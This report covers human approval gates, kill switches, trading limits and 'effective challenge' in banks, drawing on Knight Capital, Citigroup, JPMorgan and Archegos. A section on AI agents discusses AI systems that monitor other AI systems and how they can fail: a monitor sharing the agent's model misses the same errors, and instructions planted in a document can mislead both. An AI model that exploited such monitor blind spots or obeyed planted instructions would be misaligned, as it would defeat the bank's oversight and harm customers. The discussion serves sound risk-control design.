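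Two signatures make more sense for a large payment to a new recipient, where a mistaken block may take only a phone call to fix. They also work better when the signers check different things. One could compare the invoice with the order while the other confirms the account number with the supplier. Software can verify that two different people signed, but as Gong's team acknowledge, it cannot show that either understood the decision.

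An emergency release lets authorised staff move a decision past the gate when the normal process has failed. Gong's team want firms to define this route before an outage, including who may approve, what evidence they need and how the decision gets back into the normal records. Otherwise staff will improvise one under pressure.

Suppose Northmere's gate software fails at 15:00 on Friday with the payroll still waiting. Under Northmere's emergency rule, the duty risk manager and the head of payments may together release up to $500,000, but only to accounts the customer has paid before. They fill in the sign-off record on paper, and this authority ends when the software recovers or at midnight. On Monday, an officer who took no part compares each release with the paper record and enters it in the system.

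That review cannot bring the money back, so the rule limits the amount and the recipients. Northmere should not use this route for new credit lines, which can wait until Monday, or for payments with a possible sanctions match, which the law may forbid at any hour. It should also compare the emergency releases with its log of outages. If staff used the route 40 times in a quarter and only two of those were during an outage, they are using it to bypass the gate.

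### Customer appeals and the reviewer's own interests

An open-ended hold could leave a customer worse off than a refusal, because she has no decision to contest while her application is on hold. Northmere's ten-day limit on holds prevents this, and the bank should also let customers complain about the delay before the ten days are up.

After a veto, the customer needs a reason she can act on. If the bank tells the caterer that the statements belong to another company, she can send the right ones the same day, but she won't know what to correct if it says only "Your application did not meet our policy". The control software's own explanation may be no better. A code such as "Approval missing" contains nothing about her finances, and Gong's team warn that a code showing why the software withheld permission will not necessarily satisfy a duty to explain the lending decision.

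The lender's resubmission goes back to the officer who vetoed the application, but the customer's appeal should go to a different officer. A lender who resubmits has usually accepted the objection and tried to fix the problem, and the original officer knows what to check. A customer who appeals may be arguing that the officer was wrong, and few people can judge their own decisions fairly. If the new officer agrees with the customer, the application still needs a new version and a new clearance, because the veto applies to the original terms.

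Officers can also have personal interests in a case. Before opening a file, each officer should declare any family tie to the applicant, financial interest in the business or a competitor, and past work on the account in the lending division. A conflict can bias an officer toward approval or toward a veto. An officer whose brother owns a rival catering company has a reason to veto the application, and that veto would look like ordinary caution in the bank's figures.

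The assignment software can exclude the conflicts it has on record, but the brother will not be on record unless the officer mentions him, so the declaration belongs in the sign-off record. An officer who hides the connection then has to make a specific false statement, with a name and a date on it, which the bank can check against the company register.

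## Decisions too fast for individual sign-off

A credit officer at Northmere needs about 12 minutes to review a file. In May 2021 a faulty trading system at Citigroup's London broker was generating about 600 orders a second, a rate of 432,000 every 12 minutes. The per-second figure comes from the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises Britain's banks and largest investment firms, fined the broker for weak trading controls.

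Nobody could clear orders like these one at a time. Holding them for review would also defeat the purpose of many, because the price would move before the reviewer finished reading. The second line can instead help set limits before trading starts, which software then enforces on every order, and it can watch the running system for trouble and halt it entirely. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, follows this sequence, with controls before an order goes out, alerts during trading, and checks on the firm's market and credit risks afterwards.

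### Limits and the blocks that enforce them

A limit protects a firm only if something happens when an order exceeds it.

| Control | What happens at the limit | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Soft block | A warning appears | Whether to dismiss it and go ahead |
| Hard block | The software stops the order | The level of the limit, and any exception |
| Throttle | The software disables the system after a set number of repeats | When to restart |
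| Real-time alert | Someone gets a message while the system keeps running | Whether to step in |
| Kill switch | The software cancels every open order | When to press it |

The *Final Notice* (2024), a parallel penalty from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines hard blocks as limits that "individual traders" cannot override. The firm can still change the limit or make an exception. A hard block therefore works like an advance veto by the risk function on every order above a certain size, and its strength depends on the rules about who may change it.

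The level of a limit matters as much as whether it is a hard block. Northmere's $100,000 ceiling on each credit line wouldn't help if a bad update made the engine approve every small application. Customers whose applications skip the gate request $19.6 million a day, or $1.96 million an hour over a ten-hour day. Suppose the engine normally approves $1.2 million an hour of that. A hard block at $2 million an hour would never stop the fault, because customers don't request that much. A block at $1.6 million would stop the engine after 49 minutes, when it had approved about $620,000 more than usual. A block at $1.3 million would stop it after 40 minutes, but would also halt a healthy engine whenever business was 10% above normal.

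### What the American and European rules require

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, including those that let customers trade through their access (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010).

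The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to prevent two main kinds of order. The first would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The second is an erroneous order, which the firm might recognise because its price or size is out of range, too much has gone out in a short period, or it looks like a duplicate. Since the controls must prevent these orders, a report to a manager after the trade is not enough.

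The firm must also describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply, so a person now signs off on the system of controls instead of each order.

The European regulation, which has applied since January 2018, is more specific about who does what. Under its *General organisational requirements*, a person designated by senior management must authorise each trading algorithm before the firm deploys it. The firm must also set limits beforehand on the algorithm's prices, order values, number of orders and positions. Once the algorithm is running, the firm must block orders with abnormal prices, values or volumes, and cap the number of messages it sends to the market. A throttle must disable the system after a set number of repeated executions, and only a designated staff member can turn the system back on.

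The trader in charge of the algorithm monitors its trading in real time, and so does either the risk management function or a separate risk control function. The risk control function counts as independent if it does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader. Alerts must reach both monitors within five seconds. Each year the risk management function also writes a report on the algorithms and their controls, which internal audit checks and senior management approves. The British version, in the FCA's *Annual self-assessment and validation*, also makes the risk management function responsible for writing the report.

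### A legal clearance gate for blocked orders

Article 15(6) of the European regulation lets a firm send an order that its own controls have stopped, but only "in relation to a specific trade on a temporary basis and in exceptional circumstances". The risk management function must verify the release and a designated individual must authorise it.

This is a clearance gate in law, and unlike the rules on credit decisions it gives the second line a part.

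Suppose Northmere's treasury desk sells government bonds through an algorithm, with a hard block on orders above $50 million. One morning depositors withdraw more than expected, and the desk needs $80 million by noon. The software blocks the order. A risk officer then checks that the bank owns the bonds, that the price is close to the market and that the amount matches the shortfall. The deputy finance director, the bank's designated approver, authorises one order of $80 million that lapses at noon. The limit remains $50 million for every other order. If no risk officer answers, the desk has to raise the money another way.

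As with split credit applications, two orders of $40 million would avoid the gate, so the bank also needs a limit on total sales over, say, an hour. The regulation similarly requires price controls to work both on single orders and over a period.

The article leaves some doubt about whether the risk function must check each release of an order or only the procedure for releasing orders. Because the procedures must apply to a specific trade, a check on each release seems the better reading, and it is certainly the safer one for a firm to adopt. Read literally, however, the article requires verification and authorisation of the "procedures and arrangements" for releasing orders, so a firm might argue that one approval of the procedure is enough. That would allow a trader and a friendly manager to release orders repeatedly without the risk function seeing them.

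In practice, a release needs joint approval from the designated individual and the risk function, but the designated individual does not have to be independent of the business. A firm could choose the head of the trading desk, which would leave the risk function's check as the only independent part of the gate. The article provides no appeal and does not define "exceptional". If Northmere's treasury desk asked for a release three times a week, the bank should probably reconsider the $50 million limit openly, through whoever owns it, instead of treating routine business as an exception.

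Human clearance can be slow even when trading is fast, because the hard block has already separated the order from the others. Millions of other orders can pass in milliseconds while the blocked order waits ten minutes for two people to read it.

### Knight Capital and the limit that stopped nothing

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost control of the software that sent its orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an installation a few days earlier, when a technician copied new code to only seven of eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

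The new code reused an on/off setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. The function originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest the function. When orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg started up and kept sending orders even after the customers' orders were complete.

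The server turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had no firm-wide capital limit that could automatically stop orders. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block could have taken effect almost at once. Knight also had no check comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it.

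Knight relied on people watching a screen rather than on an automatic block. The monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when volumes were high. Senior staff noticed the positions when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from. While the orders continued, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

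Earlier that morning, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, the first at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not set up these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The firm also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

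Knight's compliance department, part of its second line, led a review of the controls before the rule took effect, but mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. The department did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so it had no reason to notice that a control was missing.

### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

Ten years later, Citigroup had many more controls. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to hedge part of a client trade. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

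The FCA describes how the trader's own check failed. The trader looked at a field that normally showed the basket's value. A price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. A warning box then opened with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once, then clicked "OK" on a final box that gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

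| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended to sell | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival in the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after sending them. One European share index had fallen by just over 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million. It might have lost far more if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million.

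The missing control was a hard block on a basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The London order was 111 times that size, so the same block would have cancelled all of it. London had only a soft block on total value, at $100 million, and its warning did not show the basket's total value, or "wave notional". It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The soft block let the trader continue, but a control that cannot calculate an order's value should stop the order.

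Some hard blocks were set too high. London's limit for each stock in a basket was $2 billion, which Citigroup cut to $250 million three days after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. The electronic execution desk had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. If the increase had expired automatically after a month, the desk would have had to justify it again.

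The soft blocks were weak well before the mistake. In August 2020 internal audit reported that nobody in London checked whether overrides in this order system were appropriate, and in October compliance staff reported unmonitored overrides in a related business. After a smaller incident that November, a trader on the same desk said that problems with market data often triggered the warning box. People get used to dismissing a warning that often appears for harmless reasons.

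Even a hard limit offers little protection if traders can edit it. In another Citigroup system, which quotes prices to clients, traders made about 985 changes to the maximum trade value between January 2020 and February 2021 without the firm's required approval, which they did not know they needed. Of these changes, 31 raised the limit. The second line reviewed the business's thresholds each year, but an outside reviewer found that it could not always show it had challenged the reasons for them.

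Hard blocks can also disappear by accident. Before the incident in May 2021, Citigroup's technology staff switched off a check that duplicated one in another system. A software bug also disabled the control against duplicate orders, so it triggered no alerts, and the system sent more than a million orders in one stock before staff stopped it. Firms should therefore test their blocks by trying to send orders that the blocks ought to stop, particularly after changing the software.

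### Reviewing outputs or owning the process

Citigroup's trader was a human in the loop in the ordinary sense, and clicked through three screens before the order went out. Alexander reports that officials at the Bank of England and the FSB consider this kind of oversight, in which a person checks individual outputs, inadequate for generative AI. They want firms to allocate responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before adopting the technology.

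The Citigroup case supports the officials' argument, although it did not involve generative AI. A colleague looking at the same screen would have seen the same reassuring −58,000,000. To prevent the loss, someone needed to be responsible for the whole process from the order screen to the exchange, and to notice that London lacked a limit New York had used for nine years.

Knight's failure shows the weakness of relying on responsibility alone. Less than five months earlier, in March 2012, its chief executive had signed a certificate that made clear who was responsible for the firm's controls but could not stop an order. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that the controls actually complied.

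In October 2026 the FSB called for clear triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval. This is mostly compatible with the officials' position, because they object to using output review as the main safeguard, and a trigger sends only selected actions to a person. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB ties the intensity of oversight to how important and risky a use is, and to how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. Somebody has to weigh those factors for the whole system before anyone can write a sensible trigger.

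Triggers also go out of date. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. If Northmere let a document-checking agent change customers' bank details, a trigger based on loan size would not cover the new risk. The person responsible for the process would have to spot the change and add a trigger.

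The two positions could still conflict over officers' time and over blame. Approvals leave officers less time to test limits, so a firm with a small risk team has to choose between them. A process owner may also find an approval convenient, because the officer who signed becomes the obvious person to blame. Northmere could reduce that temptation by holding the owner responsible for what reaches the gate and what the officer can see, and the officer responsible only for the review.

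### AI that monitors AI

Limits work best on things a firm can count, such as dollars, orders and messages, and an AI agent's mistakes may be harder to count. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB noted in its June draft that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. The FSB expected firms to need "AI-in-the-loop" monitoring, in which one system watches another and alerts people when performance falls or behaviour drifts. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, reported in May 2026 that some of its members were experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems.

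A monitor can read every step, but people have to review its alerts. Suppose a lending agent at Northmere takes 50,000 steps a day, 50 of them harmful. A monitor that catches 80% of the harmful steps and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 540 alerts a day, 40 of them genuine. At five minutes each, the alerts would take 45 hours to review, but Northmere's five officers have a combined 30 hours a day. Citigroup had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its usual monitoring desk was on leave, and the desk covering for it failed to escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and the team sent its first email about the incident 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

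The monitor may also miss the same problems as the agent, particularly if both use the same underlying model. If it could not recognise half of the agent's 50 harmful steps, it would miss those 25 and five of the other 25, for a total of 30 instead of ten. Instructions planted in a document might also mislead both systems. Using different models would help, but a fixed limit on how much the agent can lend would help more, because no text in a document can override it.

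Northmere could let the monitor pause an action but never release one. A false alarm would then cause a delay, and a missed error would leave the bank no worse off than without the monitor. The bank would still have to limit how many pauses reach a person, for instance by having the agent retry harmless steps automatically and sending officers only steps that move money or change a customer's records.

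People can also approve rules instead of individual decisions, as analysts do at the large bank whose AI agent proposes fraud-detection rules. According to The Asian Banker, the bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day, and the agent has helped write or update three-quarters of its card-fraud rules. Fraud losses in the first half of the 2026 financial year were more than 20% lower than a year earlier. The agent contributed to the fall, but the figures do not measure the size of its contribution or the effect of the analysts' approval on the quality of the rules.

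### Who may press the kill switch

Under the European regulation, a trading firm must be able to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately. Compliance staff must either have direct access to this kill switch or be in contact at all times with someone who does. The law therefore doesn't require firms to give the second line its own switch. A compliance officer who can only telephone a trader depends on the trader to answer and agree.

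Duffus and May want each kill switch to have a named owner, clear conditions for using it and someone responsible for explaining the failure to the regulator. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 American banking professionals, about 72% said they felt least prepared for either kill-switch procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators. Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in the result, but Knight's engineers did lack kill-switch procedures.

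A single owner can be on holiday, as Citigroup's usual monitoring desk was. Northmere could instead let any credit officer, or the duty manager in lending, halt new approvals for an hour without asking anyone. A longer halt would need the chief risk officer or a named deputy. Restarting should be harder than stopping, because the person who restarts the engine is in effect clearing all its later decisions. Northmere should require a written finding of what went wrong and the chief risk officer's signature, so that the lending division cannot restart the engine alone.

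Whether to press the switch depends on how the cost of a halt compares with the likely loss from a fault. Suppose Northmere's engine decides 1,000 applications an hour, and its approval rate jumps after an update. If the update is faulty, the engine makes 150 wrong approvals an hour at $4,000 each, or $600,000. If an hour's delay costs $20 per applicant, halting for an hour costs $20,000. Officers should therefore stop the engine if they think the chance of a fault is above about 3%, rather than wait until they are sure.

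For payments, the answer can be the opposite. Suppose Northmere handles 30,000 payments an hour, an hour's delay costs $15 per payment, and a suspected fault would cost the bank $50,000 an hour in duplicate payments. Halting all payments for an hour would cost $450,000, which is not worthwhile even if the fault is certain. If the fault affects only one type of payment, with 1,000 payments an hour, halting that type costs $15,000 and makes sense once the chance of a fault exceeds 30%. A bank therefore needs switches that halt individual payment types as well as one that halts everything. The European regulation makes selective halts possible in trading by requiring firms to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order.

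In trading, a halt can also leave a firm exposed. Citigroup's trader was selling shares to offset part of a client trade, and expected the risk system to show about $1.1 billion of exposure from that trade. If Citigroup had halted the whole desk before it could hedge, each 1% fall in the market would have cost the firm about $11 million. A large firm's sudden withdrawal may also disrupt prices for everyone else. The regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. The kill switch cancels only orders that have not yet traded, so it would not have removed the billions of dollars of shares that Knight already held.

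Duffus and May add that a kill switch has no practical value if managers won't use it because essential work would stop. They suggest manual processing, simpler rules or a reduced service as fallbacks, and want banks to test them in advance. Manual processing would barely help Northmere, whose officers can review only 150 of its 10,000 daily applications. The bank could instead keep its previous engine ready, with a $1,000 ceiling on each approval, and switch to it for an hour every quarter to check that it still works.

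## Effective challenge: what influence means and what documents show it

Northmere's chief risk officer can veto loans, set the triggers and keep a faulty engine switched off. The bank's policies describe these powers but don't show whether anyone has ever used them to change a decision. Supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for criticism that leads to changes. They developed the idea for models, so a bank has to adapt it before applying it to individual decisions.

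### Incentives, competence and influence

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, gives the standard definition of effective challenge: critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and "produce appropriate changes". Criticism that is correct but ignored does not meet this definition.

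The agencies said effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when the challengers are separate from the developers, and when pay and culture reward criticism. Competence means modelling skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the bank and support from senior management. At Northmere, a validator (someone who tests models independently) would lack the right incentives if her bonus depended on launching the engine on time. A gifted statistician who didn't know that beach cafés earn most of their money in summer would lack competence. An analyst whose reports nobody had to answer would lack influence.

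SR 11-7 was fairly flexible about organisational structure. Independence was "not an end in itself", and the agencies wanted banks to judge it by actions and outcomes. Developers could do some of the validation themselves, as long as an independent party critically reviewed their work and did additional checks.

The agencies were warier of relying on a model's users, because users are less likely to question results that favour them. Northmere's lending division would complain quickly if the engine began refusing good customers, but it would have much less reason to question an update that approved more loans and raised its staff's bonuses.

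Under SR 11-7, a bank could demonstrate influence through a pattern of cases in which validation had led it to make appropriate changes to a model or its use. The agencies also wanted control staff to have the authority to restrict models. If validation revealed significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or allow it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies were fixed. This is close to a clearance gate, because an unresolved problem keeps the model out of normal use. Control staff could grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures, subject to controls such as deadlines and limits on use.

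### What the 2026 revision changed

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance describes effective challenge as objective experts evaluating model risk and bringing about appropriate changes, from development to monitoring. They need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

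Expertise is much the same as competence, and influence remains. The main change is from incentives to independence, and a person can have one without the other. A validator who reports to the chief risk officer is independent of the lending division, but if her manager judges her by how quickly she clears a backlog of models, she has little reason to look for faults. The agencies still list misaligned incentives between development and validation teams as a conflict for banks to manage. But their new sections on validation and governance omit the earlier suggestion to tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, as well as the sentence about a pattern of changed models.

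The agencies also state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that failing to comply with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to the agencies, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank should use its existing risk management to choose controls for them. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including these two kinds. The OCC's November examiner framework now covers part of the gap.

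The definition of a model also excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Northmere's scoring engine is a model, but the rule that holds first credit lines above $50,000 probably isn't, so the guidance on validation wouldn't cover it. Northmere should still have somebody independent challenge its triggers, because a programmer who forgot to count a customer's connected companies could let dozens of large loans past the officers.

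The agencies add that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management function. They have a point, since a separate department can produce superficial reports for years. However, an examiner can check a reporting line in a minute, but needs expertise and much more time to judge rigour. A rigorous review also doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If Northmere's validators reported to the head of lending, they might still do excellent work, but the bank would need more evidence of changed outcomes to show that they did.

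### The British version

The equivalent British guidance is the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. Its five principles cover identifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. It applies only to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so a bank without that permission is outside its scope regardless of how much of its lending is automated.

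| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 | SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks of challengers | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, standing and influence | Ongoing, independent and effective challenge |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside its scope | No exclusion based on technology |
| If a bank falls short | Replaced in April 2026 | No criticism for that alone | The PRA expects the bank to fix the shortcomings |

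The British text is more specific about who must act on a challenge. According to KPMG (2023), the person or body that approves a model should make sure the bank carries out the validators' recommendations for fixing or rebuilding it. An approver who ignored a finding would have to explain why the model was still suitable. The PRA also wants each firm to give a senior manager responsibility for the whole framework.

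In April 2026 the PRA changed the statement slightly. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) show that the statement's expectations are not conditions for internal model approval, and that a firm receiving its first such permission has 12 months to comply. A firm could therefore win approval for a capital model before its validation process met the standard, though the PRA still expects firms to meet it eventually. KPMG (2026) lists fixing shortcomings against SS1/23 among the PRA's priorities for the year, and the PRA continues to raise the subject with the accountable senior managers.

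SS1/23 covers models that inform business decisions "regardless of technology", which avoids the American exclusion but leaves firms to work out how to challenge an AI system. The PRA discussed this with 21 firms in October 2025 (PRA, 2025). Participants at roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026) thought that concentrating on a model's inner workings was no longer tenable as AI models became more complex. Several wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. A competent validator might then be unable to explain why an AI model refused a café, but could still show that the model refuses the same café twice as often when the accounts arrive as photographs, which would be reason enough to restrict the model.

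### Challenging a model and challenging a decision

A validator who challenges Northmere's engine spends weeks reviewing thousands of past cases to judge whether the engine is good enough for its purpose. A credit officer who challenges a loan has one file and about 12 minutes. The validator can change every later decision but cannot recover money already lent, while the officer can stop one loan but does not change the engine.

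An officer and a validator can also reach different conclusions without either being wrong. Even a sound engine approves some loans that an officer should veto. A validator may be right to restrict an engine even when every loan the officers saw looked reasonable, because the faults were in the small loans they never saw.

Individual vetoes are still good evidence for challenging the model. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to record why staff overrode a model and to track how the overrides turned out. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, were often a sign that the model needed revision, and the same applies to vetoes.

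Suppose Northmere's officers review 9,000 files in a quarter and veto 600, of which 240 contain statements from another company. The engine evidently doesn't compare the name on the statements with the name on the form. Even if this mismatch were a tenth as common among the 9,850 applications a day that skip the officers, it would affect about 26 a day, or nearly 1,600 in the quarter. An automatic name check would do far more good than the 240 vetoes. It would also reduce the next quarter's vetoes to about 360, and a director who looked only at the total might conclude that the officers had become lenient.

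### Five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

The agencies' idea of proving influence by a pattern of changes can also apply to the other documents a bank might produce, which are ranked below from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What an examiner can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that grants authority | Its date and scope, who holds the power, and whether the software enforces it | Whether anyone has used the power |
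| A logged objection | Whether the objection came before the decision took effect, and whether anyone edited it later | Whether anyone read it |
| A reasoned reply | Who replied, and whether the reply deals with the objector's evidence | Whether the reply was an excuse |
| A changed decision or restricted model | The terms before and after, and what the bank then did | Whether the change would have happened anyway |
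| A senior person's decision reversed | Minutes, messages and the original plan | Whether the challenger was right |

A single dispute can produce all five. Northmere's policy lets validators ask the chief risk officer to restrict the engine. In March a validator records that the engine treats a seasonal business's summer sales as if they lasted all year, so beach cafés receive credit lines that are too large. The lending division replies that these cafés have defaulted no more often than other customers. The validator points out that the data covers two unusually warm summers. On 24 March the chief risk officer caps the engine's credit lines for seasonal businesses at $20,000. In April the chief executive, who has already announced a summer campaign for cafés, cancels it.

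If the record stopped at the lending division's reply, an examiner could tell only that the two sides had talked. The reply addresses the evidence, which makes it better than "noted", but a bank can write thoughtful replies to every objection and change nothing. The cap is stronger evidence of influence because the lending division lost some business because of it. An examiner shouldn't rely on the minutes alone, and can search the account system for seasonal credit lines above $20,000 that the engine opened after 24 March. If there are 14 of them, the bank didn't enforce the cap.

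The cancelled campaign ranks highest because the chief executive had the power to refuse and had something to lose by agreeing. It is also the hardest kind of evidence to interpret. The chief executive might have cancelled because a competitor launched first, so the examiner should look for messages from the time that give the reason. Such reversals are rare, and a year without one may only mean that senior people made sensible decisions. Several years without one would be more worrying in a bank where the risk function often objected to senior people's plans.

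A bank can inflate the count of changed decisions. A lender who wants $70,000 for a customer could propose $90,000, let the officer veto it, and resubmit at $70,000. The lender and the officer would then both have a changed decision to show. An examiner could look for this by comparing first proposals with the amounts customers requested.

The ranking measures influence, which is only part of effective challenge. A risk function could win every argument and still be wrong in most of them, and only testing the reviewers' own decisions would reveal those errors.

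### Proposals withdrawn before a veto

The second line can also influence decisions without a veto, because a manager who expects an objection may drop or change a plan before submitting it. Suppose Northmere's lending division prepares 12 changes to the engine in a year. It drops five after talking to the validators and submits seven, and the validators reject one. The official record shows one rejection in seven proposals, or 14%, although the validators helped to stop six of the 12 plans.

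A low veto count may therefore mean either that the business anticipates good objections or that the risk function has given up making them. The examiner can compare the lending division's project list and software drafts with the changes it formally submitted, then ask the people behind any unsubmitted changes why they didn't submit them. Some will have dropped a plan for reasons unrelated to the second line, such as cost or lack of time.

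Northmere could record such conversations in a sentence or two stating the proposal, the concern and the result. It probably shouldn't ask for more. If every informal question required a form, lenders would stop asking early, and the validators would hear about bad ideas only after the division had spent months on them.

Withdrawals matter much less for the engine's individual loan approvals. A human lender may drop a proposal because they expect the officer to object, but a scoring engine doesn't anticipate vetoes and will keep proposing the same bad loans until somebody changes the engine. The veto count is therefore a more complete record of objections to automated decisions than to human lenders' proposals. The influence that the count doesn't capture is in the discussions about the engine's design, thresholds and limits.

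### JPMorgan in 2012

Two large trading losses test the ranking. In both cases, people made the decisions, not automated systems. Traders and clients chose the positions, and managers decided whether to let them continue. Models measured some of the risk, but the response to their warnings failed.

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts). Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, made the trades. In a March 2013 report, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds between January and April 2012, or about four per trading day. The total presumably counts some unresolved breaches more than once. From January to March, the net size of the portfolio tripled from $51 billion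 to $157 billion.

The most revealing breach involved value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. In January the office's figure pushed the whole bank over its limit for several days in a row. The bank's systems reported the breach, and the chief executive approved a temporary increase in the limit from $125 million to $140 million. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, which cut the office's estimate from $132 million to $66 million and ended the breach without the traders having to sell anything.

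JPMorgan's internal task force, which reported in January 2013, found that the new model relied on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices look less volatile than they were. The bank's model reviewers had approved the model with a list of improvements to make, which the office didn't complete. SR 11-7, issued nine months before the approval, advises restricting a model until the bank has dealt with any significant deficiencies, and that advice fits this case well.

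Another of the bank's risk measures gave a much better warning. By early March it projected a possible annual loss of $6.3 billion from the portfolio. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". On 23 March the head of the office ordered the traders to stop, but by then the positions were too large to sell quickly.

JPMorgan had plenty of the weakest evidence, with limits in place and hundreds of records of breaches. It also had a changed model, which ranks much higher, but the business had pushed for that change, and it let the traders take more risk. A changed decision or model should therefore count as evidence of influence only if the challengers wanted the change.

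According to the subcommittee, the OCC, as supervisor, also received regular reports that included the breaches but didn't follow up on them. Asking how much the traders reduced the portfolio after the January breach would have helped more than another report.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos in 2021

Archegos Capital Management invested one family's fortune. It used swaps, contracts under which Credit Suisse and other banks paid it the gains on selected shares and charged it for the losses. Archegos gave the banks a deposit, called margin, to cover possible losses. When several of the shares fell sharply in March 2021, Archegos couldn't pay what it owed, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The bank had earned about $16 million from Archegos the year before.

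A committee of the bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. The firm's July 2021 report found no fraud or illegal conduct by the bank's staff, but described repeated failures to act on risks that staff had identified. In 2020 the bank's estimate of its potential exposure to Archegos rose to more than ten times the $20 million limit. A committee that oversaw risky clients discussed Archegos that September, then did not discuss it again for almost six months.

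By February 2021 the risk staff had pressed the business for more margin, and the business had proposed terms that would raise margin as risk increased. Archegos put off discussing them and repeatedly cancelled calls. The bank kept trading with Archegos, letting it add $1.48 billion of net long positions between 12 March and the default on 26 March.

An examiner visiting in early March would have found a respectable file, with limits, recorded breaches, a committee discussion and a reply from the business that largely accepted the objection. Unlike at JPMorgan, nobody at Credit Suisse had to invent a more flattering model. The business agreed that the margin was too low and negotiated while the exposure grew. The challenge had some effect, since the bank charged more margin on the new trades than on the old ones, but the increase was far too small.

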